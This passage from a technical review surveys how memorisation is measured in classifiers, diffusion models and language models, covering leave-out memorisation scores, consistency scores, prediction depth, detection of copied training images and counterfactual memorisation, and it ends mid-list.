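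The flags can still be useful if a person checks them. On average, the person would need to check about 6.5 flagged examples to find one error, compared with 100 examples from the whole dataset. Removing the flagged examples automatically is riskier, because it would delete 4,950 correctly labelled examples along with 900 mislabelled ones. If the detector responds to memorisation, rare examples are especially likely to be deleted.

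### Acting on flagged labels without a gain

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) used data on 870,514 apps and found no benefit from deleting or changing suspicious labels. An app is labelled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a later check and "stable" if it hadn't. The aim is to predict which apps Google takes down for breaking its rules, so the label is misleading when a developer withdraws an app or Google hasn't yet caught a spam app.

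The experiment used three kinds of detector. One flags apps with unusual features, another flags apps whose most similar apps mostly have the opposite label, and the third flags apps whose label differs from the prediction of a classifier that hadn't trained on them. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, under 1% of the total. The agreement is between different methods rather than between repeated predictions from one kind of network, so the experiment tests the value of acting on flags more than the hypothesis about memorisation.

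The main model combines decision trees and is not a deep network. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen removed app as more at risk than a randomly chosen stable one. Deleting the training apps all three detectors had flagged lowered the score from 0.7908 to 0.7899, and deleting all those the classifier had flagged lowered it to 0.7681. In a separate test, reversing the labels of the apps all three had flagged lowered the score from 0.7941 to 0.7935. No significance tests were run, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

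Dobles Montalvan and colleagues think the apps flagged by all three detectors are too few to affect the overall result, while the larger groups include difficult but useful cases. The test labels also contain the same kind of errors as the training labels. A model that correctly recognises a mislabelled voluntary withdrawal would be marked wrong, so a real improvement might not show. Experiments with planted noise avoid this problem because they leave the test labels unchanged.

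There is some evidence that the flagged labels were unreliable. A model trained on only 3,021 of the apps flagged by all three detectors scored 0.2518, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had learned the usual relationship between features and labels in reverse. However, two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict that relationship, so correctly labelled exceptions would have produced the same reversal.

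A comparison with malware scans is more informative, because the detectors didn't use the scans. Removed apps that the scans most strongly confirmed as harmful were flagged by all three detectors at only 0.43 times the rate for removed apps in general. This is consistent with many of the flagged apps having disappeared for reasons other than breaking the rules, even though deleting the flagged apps from the training data didn't improve the model.

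## Checking the signals against retraining without the example

A detector can find every planted wrong label in a training set and still miss most of what a network has memorised. Ordinary datasets also contain rare and ambiguous images that are correctly labelled but that a network can learn only by memorising them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, planted no errors in CIFAR-100 and still estimated memorisation scores above 0.25 for 18,099 of its 50,000 training images. If 2,000 of those images had wrong labels, a detector that flagged exactly those 2,000 would find every error but only 11% of the memorised images.

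The direct test is to train networks with and without an example and compare how often each group predicts the example's label, which is how Feldman defined the memorisation score.

### Estimating the score from random subsets

Estimating one example's score with a standard error of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that example. For 50,000 examples, that makes about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang avoid this by using each network to score every example:

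1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on it from scratch.
3. Record whether the network correctly classifies each image in the full training set, including the 30% it didn't train on.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets.
5. For each image, compare the networks that trained on it with those that didn't.

If $I_k$ is the subset for network $h_k$, the estimate for image $i$ is

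$$\widehat{\text{mem}}_i=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k]$$

Each probability is just a share of the trained networks. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 haven't, so the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2800}+\frac{0.25}{1200}}\approx 0.017$$

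Larger subsets would be closer to the full training set, but fewer networks would then lack any given image.

Training on 70% of the data probably makes images look slightly more memorised than training on all of it would. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained on subsets reached 72.3% test accuracy, against 75.9% for one trained on everything. If the networks fitted their training data completely, the average score would be about 0.28 instead of 0.24. This doesn't seem to change the ranking much. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed the original leave-one-out score for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found that the subset estimates tracked it closely.

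Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. They found 38 images with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already trained on the "left-out" images and placed them close to others of their class. Measuring memorisation therefore requires leaving the example out of all training.

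### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that networks memorise so much because the rare subpopulations within each class together make up a large part of the data. He calculates what a learner loses by failing to fit an example that is the only one of its kind in the training set.

Let $\alpha$ be a subpopulation's share of all data. The chance that it appears exactly once among $n$ training examples is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The expected share of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once is therefore

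$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In the simplest version of the model, where all labels are correct, Feldman proves that the expected test error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ for every such example the learner fails to fit. This is because a learner that gets the single training example wrong also gets later examples of that kind wrong.

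As a numerical example, he takes 50,000 subpopulations with shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a problem with ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit those examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, which is substantial compared with the best possible error of about 15%.

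The argument applies to only some wrong labels. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from the other images, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. If the image is the only one of its kind, the learner has nothing to check the label against, and it does best to memorise the given label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other.

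### What happens when memorised images are removed

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had estimated memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised images contributed somewhat more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and errors. Feldman and Zhang think this is because most randomly chosen images are easy ones that a network can do without.

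If the long-tail argument is right, a memorised image should mainly help with a few similar test images. To check this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training image on each test image, which is the same with-and-without difference measured on the test image. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

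| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in the pairs | Of these, influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

They found few pairs on MNIST, as one would expect from a dataset with little variety and thousands of images per class.

Removing all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. A large drop was to be expected there, because Feldman and Zhang had selected those images for being strongly influenced by their paired training images. These test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so accuracy on the rest of the test set barely changed.

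Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were pictures from different series that showed similar things.

Memorising examples may also help networks with new combinations of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add the values of three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each character separately could handle sums with two of these rare characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights kept them from memorising.

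### The consistency score and its cheap substitutes

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, use only the networks that haven't trained on an example. Their consistency score is the chance that such a network predicts the example's label, averaged over training sets of different sizes:

$$C_i=\mathbb E_n\Big[\Pr\big(h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I,\ |I|=n\big)\Big]$$

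The CIFAR-10 experiments used 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. Networks usually fit the examples they train on, so the first term of the memorisation score is close to 1. So at a single training-set size, consistency is roughly one minus the memorisation score.

They next looked for signals from ordinary training that give a similar ranking. The best on CIFAR-10 was the network's probability for the correct label, averaged from the start of training, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The highest probability for any class and the entropy of the prediction did slightly worse. The forgetting count was slightly worse still and needed more epochs to reach its best correlation. Distances between raw images were almost useless, with correlations of at most 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

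Learning speed need not have predicted consistency, because it is measured on images the network is training on, while consistency is measured on images left out of training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the link to the similar weight updates that images with shared patterns produce.

A signal that ranks examples well by consistency may not be good at finding wrong labels. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 images, average confidence and average accuracy each found over 95% of the altered images. The forgetting count wasn't competitive, although it had ranked the original dataset nearly as well as those two signals. The original dataset contains few wrong labels, so a signal's correlation with consistency there mostly reflects how it orders correctly labelled images.

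Even the consistency score isn't enough to decide which images to keep. On SVHN, removing the lowest-ranked training images improved test accuracy at first, but harmed it after about 10,000 removals. The mislabelled images were mostly at the bottom of the ranking, with rare but correctly labelled ones just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer errors, removing low-ranked images was no better than removing images at random.

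### Comparisons with the memorisation score itself

In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) compared memorisation scores with six substitutes. They needed the scores to decide how to treat each example in unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained network. The table gives the rank correlation between each substitute and the memorisation scores. The first four substitutes are averages over all epochs of one run.

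| Signal | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the given label | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| Highest probability of any class | −0.76 | −0.87 |
| Certainty (negative entropy) | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Change after further training on held-out data | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Curvature of the loss around the image | 0.69 | 0.70 |

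The share of epochs with a correct prediction is a single network's learning pace, and it falls as the wrong-event count rises. These correlations therefore support using that signal to measure memorisation in general, not only of planted errors. The fifth signal resembles second-split forgetting, since the network continues training on data without the example.

Later work gives similar results. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that average confidence had the strongest correlation for every transformer and dataset it tested. The 2025 continual-learning paper found a moderate to high correlation for the time at which a network learns an image for good. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes the average loss over all epochs as another substitute that needs only one training run.

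All of these signals measure how early, confidently or robustly a network learns an example, and none measures disagreement between seeds. The nearest comparison is in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared different scores for example difficulty. About 85% of the variation in the scores lay along a single direction, to which all the scores contributed almost equally. Ensemble agreement, which measures how far several networks' outputs diverge, had the weakest correlations with the other scores, the lowest being a little above 0.6.

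Disagreement may therefore contain information that learning speed lacks, or it may just be a poorer measure of the same thing. We can't tell which from these data, because Kwok and colleagues took the agreement scores from an earlier study. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the networks in that study differed in design, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the seed.

A direct test would take fairly little compute, because Feldman and Zhang published their memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One could train ten networks on the same data, record when each one learns each image, and group images with the same average learning time. If the images with more scattered learning times within a group also had higher memorisation scores, disagreement between networks would give information about memorisation that average learning time does not.

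Kwok and colleagues' results also make the correlations in the table less impressive. If nearly all difficulty scores correlate strongly with each other, a correlation of 0.8 with memorisation may only show that a signal measures difficulty. Rankings from a few runs are also unreliable. Between two sets of five runs, the median image moved in the ranking by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in CIFAR-10, and some moved much further. The scores generally varied most for difficult images, which matter most when looking for memorisation.

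### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, separate kinds of difficulty using the network's intermediate layers. At each layer, they classify an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar representations. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. A typical image has a low prediction depth, because the vote already gives that answer in the early layers.

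250 networks were each trained on a random 90% subset of CIFAR-10, so every image was in the training set for some networks and left out for others. Each image therefore has two depths, one from the networks that trained on it and one from the networks that didn't. The four combinations of very low and very high depth correspond to four types of example.

| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Type | Predictions when left out |
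|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Consistent, nearly always right |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Consistent, nearly always wrong |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Inconsistent, often wrong |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Inconsistent, sometimes right |

Mislabelled images look like a class other than their label, and so do some correctly labelled ones, such as birds in flight that resemble aeroplanes. Unclear photographs and images from rare subgroups tend to be ambiguous.

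The second row shows that networks can agree about an image they would have to memorise. Suppose networks trained without an example predict its label with probability $q$, and networks trained with it always do. Its memorisation score is $m=1-q$. If we take two networks trained without it, the chance that exactly one predicts the label is

$$2q(1-q)=2m(1-m)$$

This is highest at $m=0.5$ and zero at both $m=0$ and $m=1$. So even among networks that have never trained on the example, disagreement is greatest for half-memorised examples and can't separate fully memorised ones from fully generalised ones. Separating them requires comparing the predictions with the label.

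Baldock and colleagues also found that a test image's prediction depth in one network predicted how well 24 other networks agreed on that image. A single network can therefore provide some of the information about unseen images that an ensemble provides.

### Errors in both directions

An image near a decision boundary can be unstable without being memorised, because updates from other images keep moving the boundary and changing the prediction. Suppose networks classify a blurred photograph correctly half the time, whether or not they trained on it. Its instability is as high as possible, but its memorisation score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If training continues until every network trained on it fits its label, the score rises to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Some of the instability during training also comes from images that networks would eventually learn to classify from other images alone. The forgetting counts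 on CIFAR-10 implied that this was common.

The opposite error is to miss a memorised example because its predictions are stable. This can happen for several reasons, the simplest being that the networks have fit the training data completely. Attri and Guth found that networks then agree even on random labels.

Duplicates are harder to check, because two near-copies with the same label both get low memorisation scores. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises this as an objection to the score, since the network may have memorised both. To find the memorisation, one would have to leave out both copies. The copies also reinforce each other during training, so networks should learn them earlier and more consistently than a single unusual image.

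Medical images may have the same problem on a larger scale. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to detect tumours in small tiles cut from infrared images of prostate tissue. Their accuracy was 87.6% on the training tiles and 76.4% on tiles from new patients. The paper distinguishes memorising single images from relying on misleading features that many images share. If a network has learned something peculiar to one patient's tissue, leaving out one tile would probably change little, because the patient's other tiles remain in the training set.

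Wrong labels that follow a pattern can also look stable. Baygorrea and Gomes measured when networks began to reproduce wrong labels under pairflip noise. The onset, measured by the raw share of wrong labels reproduced, moved from 9.2 epochs to 1.8 as the noise rate rose. Much of this early matching wasn't memorisation, and correcting for chance put the onset between 6.9 and 9.8 epochs. Neither stability nor a memorisation score would reveal the error in an image that is mislabelled but generalised, such as a jacket that annotators regularly label "coat".

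The table compares the signals for different kinds of example. An "m" marks an entry based on measurements, and an "i" marks an inferred one.

| Example | Seeds disagree during training | Seeds disagree after complete fit | Dropout passes vary | Forgetting events | Learned late | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, correct label | Little (m) | No (m) | Little (i) | Few (m) | No (m) | Near 0 (m) |
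| Ambiguous | Yes (i) | No (i) | Yes (i) | Many (m) | Yes (m) | Medium to high (m) |
| Rare, correct label | Unknown | No (i) | Yes (i) | Often many (m) | Yes (m) | High if the only one of its kind (m) |
| Mislabelled at random | Yes (m) | No (m) | Yes (i) | Many or few (m) | Yes (m) | High (m) |
| Mislabelled by a pattern | Less (i) | No (i) | Less (i) | Unknown | Less so (m) | Lower (i) |
| Unusual, with a copy under the same label | Less (i) | No (i) | Less (i) | Fewer (i) | Less so (i) | Low (i) |
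| Copies under different labels | Yes (i) | Network can't fit both | Yes (i) | Many (m) | Never settled (i) | About 0.5 (i) |

The measurements come from different networks and datasets. For ambiguous and rare images, they rest partly on researchers looking at the top-ranked images. The dropout column is entirely inferred. Predictions for mislabelled images proved fragile when Maini, Mozer and colleagues removed units and when *The Loss Kernel* changed weights, but neither study used ordinary dropout passes.

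### Cost in training runs

| Method | Training runs | Further computation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence or share of correct epochs | 1 | 7% to 17% of a run |
| Forgetting events | 1 | Almost none |
| Dropout passes | 1 | About 10 predictions per example |
| Further training on held-out data | 1 | 3% to 16% of a run |
| Loss curvature | 1 | 2 to 2.4 runs |
| Turn-over dropout | 1, with a modified network | 2 predictions per example |
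| Second-split forgetting | 2, to score both halves | None |
| Disagreement between seeds | 5 to 10 | Almost none |
| Prediction depth, in and out of training | 250 | Neighbour searches at each layer |
| Consistency score | 500 to 600 for a reliable ranking | Predictions for all left-out examples |
| Memorisation score from subsets | 2,000 to 4,000 | Predictions for all examples |
| Leave-one-out score for 50,000 examples | About 5 million | None |

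The percentages come from Zhao and Triantafillou's timings. Computing memorisation scores took them about 940 times as long as training one network on CIFAR-10, and about 3,300 times as long on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet networks each took about 50 hours to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. Training all 2,000 would take one such machine more than 11 years.

### Whether the score is a fair standard

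*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises a more basic objection, that the score measures generalisation. Once networks fit every training example, an example's score depends only on how well networks trained without it predict its label. The paper instead measures how accurately a network can learn random labels attached to its training images, and finds no correlation between this accuracy and the memorisation score. But the two measures capture different things, because a network may store details of an image that it would have classified correctly without training on it. By the definition used here, that image is still a generalised example.

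The score also depends on the network's design, though only moderately among similar designs. Feldman and Zhang compared four convolutional designs on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorised largely the same images. The estimates differed more between designs whose accuracies were further apart. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found correlations above 0.91 between the consistency scores from four convolutional designs. A single image's score can still differ a lot between designs. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the difficulty scores of just eight images were usually enough to tell two designs apart without error. A published score from one network is therefore weak evidence that a different network has memorised a particular image.

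Training length matters because a network can't have memorised a label it hasn't yet fitted. Attri and Guth found that the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images was close to

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

With the batch size and learning rate fixed, $a$ was about 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and $b$ was roughly 75,000 for both. With 50,000 images, the networks need about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones. If wrong labels in a mixed training set behave similarly, many would have low scores at epoch 20 and high scores at epoch 50. With 3,125 images, random labels take about 59 epochs, so 50 would be too few. A fair comparison between a signal and the score has to use the same design, data and training length for both.

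An image's score can change when the rest of the dataset changes, even if the image itself stays the same. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 images by consistency and trained on about 400 from each group. Without the usual majority of regular images, the least consistent group learned faster, reaching over 30% accuracy near epoch 50 instead of less than 20%. The most consistent images learned more slowly because many of the similar images that supported them were missing from the training set.

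In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing the outliers most exposed to a privacy attack made other, previously safe examples vulnerable to the same attack. If memorisation scores behave the same way, removing the most memorised examples will cause the network to memorise some of those that remain, and finding them would mean training all the networks again.

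## Language and image generators: where agreement can be the sign of memorisation

A classifier has one right answer for a photograph of a dog, but a text or image generator usually has many acceptable outputs. If a generator keeps producing the same one, it may be copying a training example, so agreement among its outputs can be a sign of memorisation.

### Memorisation as reproduction

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. In a common test, researchers give the model 50 tokens of a training text and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. They count the text as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the original. For image generators, they usually check whether an output is nearly identical to a training image.

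These tests measure what a model can reproduce, whereas the memorisation score measures how its predictions change when the example is left out of training. The results can differ because a model can complete a list of the months whether or not it trained on that particular list.

Counts over epochs are also less useful for large language models, because developers often train them on most documents only once or a few times. A single pass yields one loss per document, computed before the model has learned from it, so there is no later prediction to compare. Researchers can still test the document on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

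Most of the evidence on image generators comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to training images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture.

### Repeated samples from one image generator

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used agreement to find copied images in Stable Diffusion, a model trained on 160 million images:

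1. Take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generate 500 pictures from each.
2. Divide every picture into 16 tiles. The distance between two pictures is the largest distance between matching tiles, so a shared grey background isn't enough to make them count as similar.
3. Flag a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures are all nearly identical to each other.
4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training images.

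They found 94 copies using a strict distance limit, and checking by eye brought the total to 109. Ranking the pictures by agreement let them identify 50 copies with no false alarms.

Most of these images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, partly because the search started from duplicated images. Each copy would therefore have a low memorisation score, as duplicates do in classifiers.

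Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared agreement with a signal that needs only one picture. For memorised prompts, they observed, the pictures converge on the same image whatever the starting noise, so the prompt must have an unusually strong influence. They measured this influence as the difference between the noise the network predicts with the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t,p)$, and without it, $\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$, averaged over $T$ steps:

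$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\epsilon(x_t,p)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

The table shows how well each signal separated 500 known memorised prompts from 2,000 others, which they assumed the model hadn't memorised.

| Signal | Pictures per prompt | AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in pixels | 32 | 0.68 | 81 seconds |
| Agreement in copy-detection features | 4 | 0.88 | 10 seconds |
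| Agreement in copy-detection features | 32 | 0.94 | 79 seconds |
| Influence of the prompt, first step only | 1 | 0.96 | 0.2 seconds |
| Influence of the prompt, first ten steps | 32 | 0.999 | 15 seconds |

Comparing pixels works badly partly because some memorised pictures copy a training image's layout but change its colours. Copy-detection features come from a network trained to recognise altered copies, so they tolerate such changes. Agreement is visible only in finished pictures. After ten of the 50 steps, the copy-detection features did worse than guessing. Agreement does flag memorised prompts, but it is a late effect of the prompt's influence, which one can measure directly and earlier.

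### Perturbing a single generation

A memorised image can also survive changes made partway through generation. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained a model on ten photographs of faces. They added a little noise to an image, let the model remove it, and then repeated both steps. With a training image, both results were close to the original. With an unfamiliar face, both were far from the original but close to each other, which suggests that the model had moved the face to a training image and then returned to it on the second pass. A model trained on 100,000 faces gave much less similar results on the two passes.

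In classifiers, memorised predictions were more fragile than others when researchers removed units or changed the weights. Pavlova and Wei instead disturbed the input and left the network intact. A network may store an image in a way that is easy to damage but still reproduce it from many nearby inputs.

Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, found a similar effect during generation. Beyond a certain point, small disturbances changed the outcome much less when the model was producing a memorised face than a new one. Near the end of generation, their detector estimates how evenly the network responds to input changes in different directions. Its AUC was 0.956 for a standard diffusion model and 0.870 for rectified flow, a related type of model.

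*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memorisation causes instability, but it measures the size of each denoising step, not whether repeated generations differ. Its method flags a prompt when the steps fall outside the range typical of ordinary prompts, and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 this gave an AUC above 0.999. The result is compatible with agreement being a possible sign of memorisation, because a model can take unusually large steps and still produce the same picture every time.

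Two other detectors don't use agreement between outputs either. In *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) combine the strength and direction of the prompt's influence. In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) test a whole network for very large updates near the end of generation. They argue that such updates are necessary but not sufficient for memorisation.

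### Models trained on separate data

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of faces, with 1 to 100,000 images per model. Both models in a pair then generated a face from the same starting noise.

With up to 100 images, each model produced a near-copy of one of its own training images, so disagreement between the two outputs indicated memorisation. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble the images in either training set, so agreement indicated generalisation.

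The researchers had removed duplicates, which matters because two models could also agree by memorising copies of the same photograph. Agreement also doesn't show that the models learned the true distribution of faces, since both could share a bias.

Agreement also depends on how much noise is in the image. Pavlova and Wei repeated the comparison and measured whether two models trained on 100,000 faces each would change a noisy image in the same direction. The directions were very similar when there was a lot of noise, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 when there was very little, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The models had learned the same overall structure of a face but still differed in fine detail.

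When models share their training data, agreement between them no longer distinguishes memorisation from generalisation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, trained different models on the same CIFAR-10 images and started them from the same noise. The models agreed when the training set was small enough to memorise, and agreed again when it was large enough for them to generate new images.

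The agreement on small sets has a simple mathematical cause. Suppose a noisy image $x$ is a training image plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For training images $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This formula contains only the training images and the noise level, so every network that fits the training set perfectly computes the same function, whatever its seed or design. For example, suppose each image is a single brightness value and one model trains on 0.2 and 0.8. For a noisy value of 0.65 with $\sigma=0.1$, its best estimate is 0.80. Any other model trained on the same two values would also output 0.80, but one trained on 0.4 and 1.0 would output 0.43.

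*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses the agreement between models trained on separate data, using a linear structure in what diffusion models learn. The results may not apply to other image generators, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found little agreement between models of two older types, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders.

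### Whether the variation includes exposure to the example

How to interpret agreement depends on whether the models or samples differ in their exposure to the example during training.

| What varies | Exposure | If memorised | If generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of a classifier, during training | Same | Disagreement while only some runs have fitted the label | Agreement from early on |
| Seed of a classifier, after complete fit | Same | Agreement | Agreement |
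| Starting noise of one image generator | Same | Agreement | Varied outputs |
| Training data, with the same starting noise | Different | Disagreement | Agreement |

When only one of two models has trained on an example, disagreement between them suggests memorisation, because the other model can't have memorised it. Suppose a model always reproduces an example it has trained on, and reproduces one it hasn't with probability $q$. The two models then differ with probability $1-q$, which is the example's memorisation score. If both have trained on the example, they never differ, whatever the score.

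If exposure is the same, what agreement indicates depends on how many outputs would be acceptable without memorisation. Thousands of pictures would suit a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", so memorisation reduces the variety, and agreement can be a sign of it. A classifier that generalises gives one answer for a photograph of a dog, so agreement is normal. An image prompt that leaves little room for variation, such as "a plain blue sky", could also produce similar pictures without memorisation.

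Models can also agree on which examples they memorise. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million images and found copies of 1,280 training images. According to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), which images were memorised hardly depended on the model, so some images seem easier to memorise than others.

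### Leaving documents out of a language model's training

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the memorisation score to text. They replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They called the difference in this share between models trained with and without the document counterfactual memorisation. For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the collection. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 hadn't.

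On news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in held-out ones, so the average score was roughly 0.17. Unusual text, such as tables, pages in capital letters and documents in several languages, had the highest scores, up to about 0.65. A report of one particular event scored 0.28. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because the models could learn the template from other copies.

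The hardest documents also had low scores, since even the models that trained on them couldn't predict them well.

Tests of whether a model reproduces its training text tend to flag text with many copies, while counterfactual memorisation falls as the number of copies rises. The models had only about 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 epochs, although they started to overfit after about five. The scores don't show how much a large model memorises in one pass over its training data.

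### Changing the prefix instead of the training set

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by varying the text that comes before a sequence. They compare how likely the model is to produce a continuation $s$ after its original prefix $p$ with how likely it is after $c$ random prefixes $q_1,\dots,q_c$ from the training data:

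$$R=\frac{P(s\mid p)}{\frac1c\sum_{j=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_j)}$$

They count a sequence as memorised only if both $P(s\mid p)$ and $R$ are high. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.2 after "The murder was committed by" and an average probability of 0.01 after random prefixes. Then $R$ is 20. For an unusual name with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.00001, $R$ is 20,000, so the model has tied that name to the particular prefix.

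Here agreement across prefixes suggests generalisation, whereas agreement across starting noise suggested memorisation. This is because changing the prefix removes the cue for the memorised text, but changing the starting noise leaves the image prompt, which is the cue for the memorised image.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences from Wikipedia articles, which required 50 retrained models per seed. The correlation was an encouraging 0.71, but the sample was small. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under a reproduction test were common continuations. So were about 40% of the sequences in a set where each occurs only once in the training data.

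The model has trained on every sequence it scores, so the ratio can't replace a comparison with a model trained without the sequence. If a model had memorised a slogan so firmly that it produced the slogan after many prefixes, the ratio would class it as common.

### Checkpoints and seeds

When a model goes through its data once, only the checkpoints saved after it reaches a document have been trained on that document. But the model also gets better at predicting text in general between an earlier checkpoint and a later one. To correct for this, one can measure how much the loss falls on similar documents that neither checkpoint was trained on. If the loss falls by 0.6 on the document and by 0.2 on the others, about 0.4 of the drop probably comes from training on the document.

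*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, so that researchers can compare ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds. The paper leaves memorisation to later studies.

Each run has its own data order, so halfway through, some runs will have trained on a given document and others won't have. Their disagreement at that point could reveal memorisation, much as leaving the document out would. If every run eventually trains on the same documents, this difference disappears by the end. Final models from different seeds may still disagree about a document, but not because only some of them trained on it.

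### A teacher, a baseline and 706 memorised texts

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, used differences between models to predict memorisation. In distillation, a small model called the student learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. They trained three models on the same million web texts:

- a teacher with 12 billion parameters
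- a student with 1.4 billion, trained to match the teacher
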